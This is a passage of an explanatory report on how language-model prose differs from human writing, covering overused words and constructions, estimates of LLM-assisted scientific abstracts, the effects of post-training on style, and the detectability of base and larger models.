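| Feature | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("Stuffing his mouth, Joe ran out") | 527% | 261% | 102% |
| Nominalizations ("development", "robustness") | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Pairs joined by a conjunction ("nouns and verbs") | 194% | 170% | 97% |
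| Passives that name no agent | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| Contractions | 60% | 139% | 129% |
| "Because" | 20% | 38% | 105% |

People used about 1.7 present participial clauses per 1,000 words, so a 500-word human passage typically has one or none, while GPT-4o writes four or five. These clauses and the extra nominalizations make the model's prose dense and noun-heavy, even when it is continuing a conversation or a script. Other habits are specific to one model family. GPT-4o uses far fewer contractions than people do, while the tuned Llama uses more.

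Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. GPT-4o used participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, compared with 4.8 for GPT-4o Mini, and the larger tuned Llama used them at 2.6 times the human rate, compared with 2.2 for the smaller one. Post-training made a much bigger difference than size, since both base Llamas used most features at close to human rates.

Base-model text can be told apart from human text even though the average rates of these features are similar. A logistic regression that weighed each feature separately distinguished the two with only about 75% accuracy. Random forests, which can also use combinations of features, scored between 89% and 95%, even on a second collection of texts. So the base models must combine these features differently from people, in ways that the averages don't show.

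The patterns carry over only partly to other models and kinds of writing. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to research abstracts by people and by GPT-3.5, the one trained on GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, while those trained on the base Llama models did no better than guessing.

The differences in vocabulary were more extreme. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. People use these words too, mostly in fiction, but GPT-4o also used them in news and academic prose. The base models did not overuse any words this way, which again points to post-training. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research that identifies human feedback as one possible cause.

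Lists of overused words need checking by hand. The smaller base Llama's most overused word was "Deborah", at 52 times the human rate, largely because one passage repeated it 308 times. The tuned Llamas overused "continuation" because they sometimes began their output with "Here is the continuation of the text".

Whether a model overuses a construction can also depend on the kind of writing. Nieth and colleagues combined Biber's features into broader dimensions, one of which runs from involved (personal and interactive) to informational. All the models they tested wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. In research papers, most of the models used a more narrative style than people did. Genre may also affect how often models deny one description in order to offer a grander one. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes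 a preprint with early signs that models overuse this figure in some genres and underuse it in others.

### Excess vocabulary

Matched texts depend on the researcher's choice of models and prompts, which may not be the ones people use. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoided that choice in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* by adapting a method from the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues did the same with word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database.

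For each word, they computed the share f of a year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They projected the share for 2024 from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it:

$$e = f_{2022} + 2\max(f_{2022}-f_{2021},\,0).$$

Suppose a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 5.5% in 2024. If the observed share in 2024 was 9.0%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points and the ratio is about 1.6. For a word whose share was falling, the formula projects the 2022 share unchanged, which keeps the estimates of excess low.

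The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The gap highlights common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points above the projection. From that gap, Kobak and colleagues conclude that a language model wrote or edited at least 5.2% of all 2024 abstracts.

A gap gives a lower bound because a model can add a word to an abstract only if someone used a model on it. Let s be the share of abstracts that a model processed, m the share of those that contain the word, and o the observed share among all abstracts. If the other abstracts contain the word at the projected rate e, then

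$$o = (1-s)\,e + s\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{o-e}{m-e} \ge \frac{o-e}{1-e} \ge o-e.$$

The share of model-processed abstracts that contain a given word is unknown, but it cannot exceed 100%, so a rise in the word's frequency sets a minimum for the share of abstracts that models processed. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, calculate this minimum for the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection, against a projected 33%. The 17-point gap means that models processed at least 17% of the abstracts. Some of the processed abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so the tighter bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

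The gap is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between the actual abstracts and the projected ones. To raise the bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The gap was 13.6 points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial", "insights" and "within". They published the average, concluding that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were processed with LLMs.

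Running the same analysis on earlier years tests whether such changes are normal. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all of them about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Most of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, such as "underscores" and "showcasing", and two thirds of the style words were verbs. A new research topic does not easily explain a sudden rise in such words.

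Some words have become rarer instead. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the method to Korean and found that by 2024, verbs meaning "promote" and "explore" were twice as common as projected. The most common plain verb in Korean research prose, roughly "take a look at", fell from 21% of abstracts in 2020 to 9.9% in 2026. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) report that even "the" and "of" have declined in English research abstracts, and that most of the models they tested use both words less than people do.

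The bound of 13.5% was probably far below the true share of abstracts processed with a model. Holzwarth and colleagues used the tighter formula and chose sets of words so common that nearly every processed abstract should contain at least one of them. For abstracts in PubMed Central, a collection of open-access papers, they estimate a share of 31% in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers in December 2025, they estimate 89%.

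Growth in paper length can inflate the estimate for full papers, but it hardly affects the one for abstracts. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, applied the same kind of estimate to the full text of astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025. When they replaced the marker words with neutral ones such as "galaxy" and "observed", which there is no reason to expect models to favor, they got 51%. Astronomy papers had grown longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. If biomedical papers have grown too, the 89% may be too high. Holzwarth and colleagues also repeated their estimate on random 255-word excerpts, where paper length cannot have this effect, and found 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections in December 2025.

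Saad and Ting instead counted occurrences of marker words per word of text, and estimated that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had help from a model. This estimate assumes that the marker words would have kept rising at their pre-2020 pace. Their other assumptions about this trend gave estimates as high as 80%. With hundreds of thousands of papers, the observed frequencies are almost exact, so most of the uncertainty comes from the projection.

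### How the markers have changed

"Delve" was the best-known marker of ChatGPT's prose, but newer models have largely stopped using it and "intricate". Geng and colleagues found this by having models from several years rewrite the same abstracts. Saad and Ting estimate that "delve" peaked in model-assisted astronomy papers in 2024 and then fell back towards its old rate, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Their 38 marker words together appeared 3.5 times as often in assisted papers as in unassisted ones in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Some of that decline may come from authors deleting words they know look suspicious.

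Other words have replaced the old markers. According to Geng and colleagues, newer models such as DeepSeek's and GPT-5 tend to use "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words began to exceed their projected frequency in real titles in 2025. "Together" first became rarer in abstracts and then rebounded, probably because older models tended not to use it and newer ones do. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, a study of 1.25 million articles from one publisher, Thelwall (2026) likewise found that some marker terms declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising.

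For the wider web, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counted four markers in a sample of English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list, and negative parallelism is the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y". The AI vocabulary is a set of 27 words and phrases, from "tapestry" to ordinary ones such as "key" and "significant", which Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release of ChatGPT* lists in full. The rates are per 10,000 words:

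| Period | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Second half of 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Second half of 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Pew's headline figures, such as a doubling of AI vocabulary, compare 2026 with the first half of 2023. The pages from that first period were published at most a few months after ChatGPT's release and may have been an unusual sample. Since the second half of 2023, AI vocabulary has risen by only about a fifth and negative parallelism by a quarter, while em dashes have become 2.7 times as common. AI vocabulary and negative parallelism both declined slightly in the latest period.

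Some new models had already stopped overusing em dashes while the marks were still spreading on the web. In August 2026 *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from short summaries, without consulting the web. The human and machine texts totalled 1.2 million words. According to the main results, as quoted by John Gruber on his technology blog Daring Fireball, only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest. The models wrote longer sentences than people did, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. The word they overused most was "and".

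*The Economist* also compared the machine texts with American journalism and popular novels, to make sure it wasn't just measuring its own house style. But some of the differences may come from the task. *The Economist* attributes part of the missing punctuation to the lack of quotations from experts, and a model working only from a summary has few quotations to use.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports a larger comparison by the marketing agency Graphite. Nine models wrote articles on the same 10,000 topics as human authors, and Graphite looked for words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model used much more often than people did. It found nearly 13,000, of which 65% were specific to a single model family. GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people. Claude Opus 5 uses "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often, and Gemini 3.1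 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often.

Markers also differ between versions from the same company. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol share only 45% of the markers that Graphite found in either model. Astra uses the best-known markers, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people do, but it has about 3,700 others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses em dashes 99% less often, but Graphite still found 2,548 words and patterns that it uses at least twice as often as people do (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). A list of markers therefore describes particular models at a particular time, and someone who relies on an old list could mistake a change in markers for a move towards human writing.

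### One text and many texts

Even an extreme marker is a poor detector on its own. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, flagging every text that contains "tapestry" would catch 23% of GPT-4o's passages. If this rule flagged no human passages, its balanced accuracy would still be only 61.5%, because it would miss the other 77% of GPT-4o's passages.

Many markers are rare. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words in engineering abstracts. Abstracts average about 189 words, so even the higher rate amounts to only about one abstract in 650, and almost all abstracts lack the word whether or not a model helped write them.

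Common markers have the opposite weakness, because people often use them too. The 25% bound from "these" assumes that every processed abstract contains the word. The other 75% of abstracts contain it at the projected rate of 33%, so unprocessed abstracts with "these" make up another 25% of the total. Under this assumption, an abstract containing "these" is equally likely to have been through a model or not.

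The same weak marker becomes strong evidence across a collection. Based on the projection, we would expect about 330 of 1,000 abstracts to contain "these", with a standard deviation of about 15 if the abstracts are independent. At the observed rate, 500 would contain it, which is more than 11 standard deviations higher. Chance cannot explain that difference, but the count does not show which abstracts a model processed.

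Marker words can become more common for reasons other than machine-generated text. Word frequencies drift, and studies of podcasts suggest that people may have picked up some of these words from models. Control words help to show how inaccurate a projection can be. In the engineering abstracts, marker words appeared 81.8% more often than projected between March 2023 and December 2025, while four control words appeared 15.6% less often than projected. An error of that size could not account for most of the rise in marker words.

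A classifier that combines many features can identify a single text as human or machine-written. GPT-4o used most of the 66 features at rates within a factor of two of the human rates, yet a random forest that used all 66 distinguished the model's 500-word passages from human ones with about 98% accuracy.

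## Does post-training move models away from human writing?

By most measures, post-training moves models away from human writing, at least in English. When a base model and its post-trained version continue the same human text, the base model's continuation is usually much harder for detectors to distinguish from a person's. It is less clear which part of post-training causes this difference, and some detectors and features do not fit the pattern.

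### Continuing the same openings

Anand and colleagues took 100 openings of 75 to 100 tokens from each of five kinds of human writing: research abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, student essays and news. They had eight pairs of base and post-trained models, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, continue these openings with the same sampling settings. As reported earlier, Pangram flagged about 9% of the base continuations and nearly all of the post-trained ones, and GPTZero showed a similar gap.

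They also compared the texts without a detector, by searching about 3.5 terabytes of mostly pre-2023 text. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting at that word that also appears verbatim in the collection. The table gives the mean length of these runs in words.

| Kind of writing | Human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
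| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Student essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order is the same in every row, but the human figures are probably too high. The collection includes student essays from the same website, research papers and years of Reddit posts, so a search may find the human text itself. It covers the source of the opinion pieces less directly, so that row is a fairer comparison. In that row, the base models score 1.0 words below people, and post-training lowers the score by only another 0.3. By this measure, most of the gap between model and human text exists before post-training, whereas almost all of the rise in Pangram's flag rates comes after it. Overlap is a rough guide, though, because a model can also score high by reciting memorized text.

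The base and post-trained models received different prompts. A base model received the opening as plain text, sometimes with a short label such as "The following is a short story." A post-trained model received a chat message asking it to write, for example, a news article from a summary, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the opening. Anand and colleagues chose this format because post-trained models wrote noticeably worse when continuing plain text. But some of the gap could then come from asking for an article instead of giving the model plain text to continue.

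When three post-trained models were given the plain-text prompts, the share of their texts flagged was still higher than for the matching base models, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. So the prompt format explains part of the gap for some models, but a large gap remains with plain-text prompts.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found the same pattern with much shorter openings. They gave models only the first sentence of 256 human-written passages and scored only the text the models added. For Llama 3 8B, the detectors assigned these average probabilities of human authorship:

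| Detector | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3 8B. They were also similar when the first sentence came from a machine-written passage, although human first sentences made the continuations look slightly more human.

### Is base-model text close to human writing, or just unfamiliar to detectors?

A detector may pass base-model text because it is close to human writing, or because the detector has seen little of it in training. *SPADE* shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Its detector learns one artificial prompt for human text and another for machine text, and classifies a new text by which prompt makes it more probable. All the machine texts used for training came from post-trained models. The AUROC on texts from three families of older models was:

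| Family | Post-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| MPT | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.78 |

*SPADE* suggests that the drop may come from the choice of training texts, or from prompts having less influence on what base models write. Either way, the base models' texts were measurably different from human ones. Under the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, the base models' AUROC of 0.78 requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.33. The minimum for the post-trained models is about 0.66.

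A direct comparison of grammar and style doesn't depend on what text a detector was trained on. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave models the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English and compared the continuations with what each author wrote next. It scored each text on six of Biber's dimensions, such as how narrative the text is and whether it relies on the reader knowing the time and place ("here", "yesterday") or spells out what it refers to.

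The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift in style was about as large as the shift between the first and second parts of a human text. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also stayed close to them, especially on the dimension concerning time and place. Most other models became much more explicit on that dimension, and most also became more informational and less personal.

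Two sources with similar averages can still be distinguishable, as in Reinhart and colleagues' results for smaller base Llamas. The average for a post-trained model can also mislead. The post-trained Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which all had nearly the same extreme scores, so its average shift reflects both a change of style and these failures.

The advantage of base models may not hold in other languages, because a base model can imitate human writing only in a language it has learned well. In Czech, neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable text, so the study had no true base model to compare. The model closest to human writing was a post-trained one, Claude 3 Opus, and its shift was nearly as large as that of the worst models in English.

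### Why post-training changes the writing

Once a base model fits existing text well, training it further towards a different goal will usually make that fit worse, although it may improve the fit to some narrower kind of writing.

Instruction tuning trains a model on a narrower range of writing than pretraining does. The examples are responses to requests, often in a single helpful and orderly voice. Even a model that learned them perfectly would write like their authors, which may be other language models.

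Addressing a model as an assistant can bring out part of this style without more training. The benchmark study tested two prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a short instruction to continue each text in the same style. The other was ChatGPT's long system prompt from late 2023, followed by a request to continue. With the system prompt, the style of the model's English texts shifted by a similar amount in every genre. These texts were more like those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like the ones GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with the short instruction.

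The preferences of human raters are another possible cause. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigated whether they could explain why models overuse certain words. The study first had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words in the base model's text to 125 in the post-trained model's, and "nuanced" rose from about 1 to 51. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did. For 813 of them, post-training moved the model away from human usage, since the post-trained version also used them significantly more often than they appeared in the human-written second halves of the same abstracts.

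Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains overused words. The post-trained Llama wrote up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They removed versions with the best-known AI words, such as "delve", because readers might recognize them. From the rest they built 30 pairs of about 105 words each, in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They asked 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, which version they preferred.

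After Juzek and Ward excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favored the version with more overused words. The choices are not independent, because each participant made up to 20 and each pair received more than 100. A regression that allows for differences among people and pairs also gives 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. This result is suggestive at best, since it is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, compared with three if the choices were independent. Juzek and Ward report the regression as highly significant, but that test compares the rate with zero, not 50%.

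The preference also varied by word. In a comparison Juzek and Ward had not planned, only 46.6% of choices favored the version with more overused words when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may have noticed the word and disliked it. If raters do prefer overused words, the reason is unclear. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that the preferences may reflect the raters' age or dialect.

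Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because RLHF does not reproduce preferences in proportion. In the usual procedure, which Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, also follow, developers fit the reward model so that the difference in reward between two responses, A and B, predicts how often raters prefer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

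A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. The idealized RLHF solution described earlier multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. It therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.096/β).

Suppose the instruction-tuned model was equally likely to write A or B. With β = 0.05, the odds become 6.8 to 1, so the model writes A 87% of the time. With β = 0.02, it writes A more than 99% of the time. A model that matched the raters' preferences would write A only 52.4% of the time. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, but favoring whatever scores slightly higher could make a model's wording much more uniform than the raters' preferences would justify.

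### Supervised tuning and RLHF separately

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot show which stage of post-training changed its writing. Xu and Zubiaga tested the stages separately, using Llama 7B, a model from 2023. They compared the base model, a version after supervised tuning on example responses, and a version after RLHF, on two tasks. With 100 human and 100 machine texts for each comparison, the AUROC was:

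| Task and detector | Base | Supervised tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction task, each stage made the text easier to detect by about the same amount. On the question task, detectability did not rise consistently. With so few texts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

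Length probably explains part of the rise on the instruction task. Average response length tripled after supervised tuning and increased again after RLHF, and both detectors generally worked better on longer texts. For example, when asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model produced one sentence, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the RLHF version produced a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. The human texts for this task were biomedical answers written by experts, so the detectors may also have picked up differences in subject.

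The training data differed between the tasks too. For the instruction task, an earlier OpenAI model wrote the example responses, and other language models simulated human preferences. For the question task, the examples were people's answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. This may be why tuning raised detectability on the instruction task but not consistently on the question task, since a model trained on human answers is probably less likely to pick up the habits of machine writing. But many Stack Exchange answers also contain code, which GPTZero may handle poorly, and that could also account for the difference.

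Xu and Zubiaga also report that the outputs became less diverse. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after supervised tuning and 0.18 after RLHF. But longer texts repeat more sequences anyway, and the average similarity in meaning between outputs showed no steady trend (0.06, 0.09 and 0.07). These figures are weak evidence that RLHF makes a model's writing less varied, rather than just longer.

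### One direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the change in style inside the models. As a neural network processes a text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers averaged these activations for a base model and for its post-trained version, then subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction in the space of possible activations. They removed the activations' component along that direction while the post-trained model was writing, and measured how often detectors flagged the new text.

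Removing one direction lowered the share of texts that Pangram flagged by between 73 and 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models. Such large drops would be unlikely if post-training had changed the writing through many unrelated adjustments. In the four models where removing random directions was also tested, the share fell by at most 1.6 points. Pangram was used to choose which layer's direction to remove, so its results may overstate the effect. The share flagged by Binoculars, which was not used for that choice, also fell in the same seven models, by 11 to 59 points.

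The direction affects more than style. A language-model judge rated the altered text less fluent and less relevant than ordinary post-trained text, and some passages became ungrammatical. Part of the drop in detection may therefore come from worse writing. Base-model text has a similar weakness, since the judge preferred post-trained text to it for fluency in about 94% of comparisons.

Removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by only about 6 points for OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B and 10 points for the smallest Qwen model. The rate fell by 36 points for Mistral 7B and by 73 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tülu and Llama Instruct start from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from how the two developers post-trained it.

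Versions of Tülu saved during post-training suggest when the change happened. After supervised tuning alone, removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the kind of writing. After the later stages, removing it had almost no effect except on news. Those stages may have spread the detectable style across more than one direction. These results show how much of the detectable style the method could remove at each stage, not how detectable the model was.

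### Exceptions to the pattern

Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector Anand and colleagues used that did not flag post-trained text more often than base-model text. They attribute this to the detector's unreliability, because it flagged more human texts than the better detectors did. But in their evaluation it was more accurate than Binoculars (88% against 82%), which did flag post-trained text more often, so unreliability does not fully explain the result.

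The sampling settings may have contributed, because Fast-DetectGPT is sensitive to truncation and all the models, base and post-trained, used top-p sampling with p = 0.95. Fast-DetectGPT also gave a higher AUROC for the base model than for the RLHF version in Xu and Zubiaga's question task. Pangram can therefore classify a base model's text as human even when the text is unusually predictable.

Post-training can also push the same feature in opposite directions. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. For comparison, Freeburg used eight published essays by people. The rates are per 1,000 words:

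| Source | Em dashes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Published essays | 3.23 |

Freeburg's explanation begins with Markdown, a system for formatting plain text that often uses dashes to mark boundaries. Base models are trained on a lot of Markdown, so they may learn to use dashes to divide text. Post-training then strengthens or removes this habit, depending on the company. As evidence, Freeburg notes that telling GPT-4.1 to write plain prose eliminated its headings and bullet points but left 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

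The evidence that post-training multiplied em dashes in OpenAI's models is indirect, because Freeburg did not test an OpenAI base model. The figure for the base Llama comes from ten samples, so it probably represents only a few dashes. Human usage also varies widely. The eight essays range from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, and a single essay with GPT-4.1's rate would fall within that range. On average, however, GPT-4.1 used about three times as many em dashes as the essayists, and the post-trained Llama used none.

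## Are larger and newer models harder to detect?

Larger base models tend to be somewhat harder to detect than smaller ones. Newer assistants are often hard to detect when they first appear, at least partly because detectors have not yet been trained on their text. A new assistant usually has both more pretraining and more post-training than its predecessor, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. These effects can be opposite, since more pretraining brings a model closer to its training text and post-training usually moves it further away.

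### What pretraining loss implies

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability that it assigns to the next token of existing text. If H is the distribution of that text and M is the model's, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_H[-\log M] = \mathbb{E}_H[-\log H] + \mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M).$$

A language model's cross-entropy loss per token is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it would be even to someone who knew the true probabilities. The second is the KL divergence from the text to the model. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) notes that the entropy is constant, so training can reduce only the KL divergence.

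Nobody can measure the entropy of human text directly, but researchers can estimate it from how the loss falls as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it should equal the entropy. The other two terms estimate the KL divergence.

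The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16. Before rounding, they add up to about 0.25 nats per token. By the chain rule, that is about 123 nats over a 500-token text. In the earlier two-word example, 5 nats over 500 tokens were enough for 94% accuracy.

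Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later revised the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the data points, which they reconstructed from a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published formula. Their formula puts the entropy at 1.82 nats per token and Chinchilla's divergence at only 0.16, or 78 nats over 500 tokens. The two formulas predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla (1.94 in the original and 1.97 in the revision) but divide it differently between entropy and divergence.

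The table applies both formulas to three sizes of model, each with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Nats per token, 2022 fit | Nats per token, 2024 fit | Nats per 500 tokens, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.89 | 0.71 | 356 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 0.16 | 78 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.11 | 0.06 | 30 |

From the first row to the last, training computation grows about a millionfold, while the divergence shrinks by a factor of 8 or 12. Even a divergence of 30 nats is far too large for Pinsker's inequality to rule out near-perfect detection. To guarantee a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.1 on 500-token texts, the model in the last row would need roughly a billion times as many parameters and training tokens, if the 2024 formula still held at that scale.

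It may well not hold. The entropy term is the formula's value at infinite size, so it depends on extrapolation more than any other prediction does. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found alternative fits to four sets of real training runs, each at least as good as the standard procedure's fit. When these fits were extended to much larger models, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. For a measured loss, any error in the estimated entropy produces an equal and opposite error in the divergence. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats per token for their entropy estimate, which amounts to 15 nats over 500 tokens.

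A large KL divergence also does not imply a large TV. Much of the remaining divergence may come from names and facts that people know but to which the model assigns low probability. A detector could use these only if it had an accurate estimate of how probable they are in human writing. The divergence is measured from the whole training collection, not from any one kind of human writing.

### Detection results for base models

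The first measurements across model sizes came from OpenAI's GPT-2, a family of base models from 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the frequencies of words and word pairs:

| Sampling | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, untruncated | 88% | 74% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 97% | 93% |

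The bound on TV for untruncated text falls from 0.76 to 0.48, but most of that drop comes from the classifier. When OpenAI trained a RoBERTa detector on top-p samples from the largest model, its accuracy was about 96.7% on untruncated text from the smallest model and 94.4% on text from the largest. TV for the largest model was therefore at least 0.89. The accuracy of a similar detector trained only on the smallest model's text fell from 99.2% to 85.0% over the same range. These results all fit OpenAI's conclusion that larger models would become harder to detect, but the text used to train the detector mattered more than the size of the model.

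In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 30 raw continuations from each of several base models. Pangram flagged eight from OLMo 2 7B, one from OLMo 2 32B and 14 from Qwen3 8B. They suspect that Qwen3 8B's high rate comes from synthetic text in its pretraining data. The difference between the two OLMo models suggests that size has an effect, but 30 texts per model are too few to measure it.

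Synthetic text in the pretraining data limits how closely a larger model can match human writing. A model with zero divergence from its training collection would reproduce the machine-written part too. If 24% of the documents were machine-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web in August 2026, such a model could differ from human writing by a TV of up to 0.24. More parameters would not remove this difference. Developers may filter out some of this text, but they also add synthetic text on purpose.

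Loss is also a limited guide to detectability because it measures how well a model predicts the next token of a human text, whereas a model that is writing has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect of this difference in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program, and let it continue without truncation. They then used the model's probabilities to compare how unpredictable its text and human text were.

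A perfect model's own text should be as predictable to it as human text, but the models' own text grew less predictable as it got longer, while human text stayed about the same. For articles and stories, the gap hardly shrank with model size in two older model families. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, it was only about a quarter smaller in a model ten times as large. For code, it shrank by about half.

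Cao and colleagues suggest that the many rare words and ideas in ordinary text are the cause. A model will have seen some of them only once, however much text it learns from, and its next predictions become less reliable after it produces one of these. Code has fewer rare items, which would explain why models improve faster on it. This gap is the average difference that a log-probability detector relies on, so untruncated text from a large base model may remain detectable long after the model's loss has become very low. Truncation reduces the gap but leaves its own trace.

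### Two generations of models writing news

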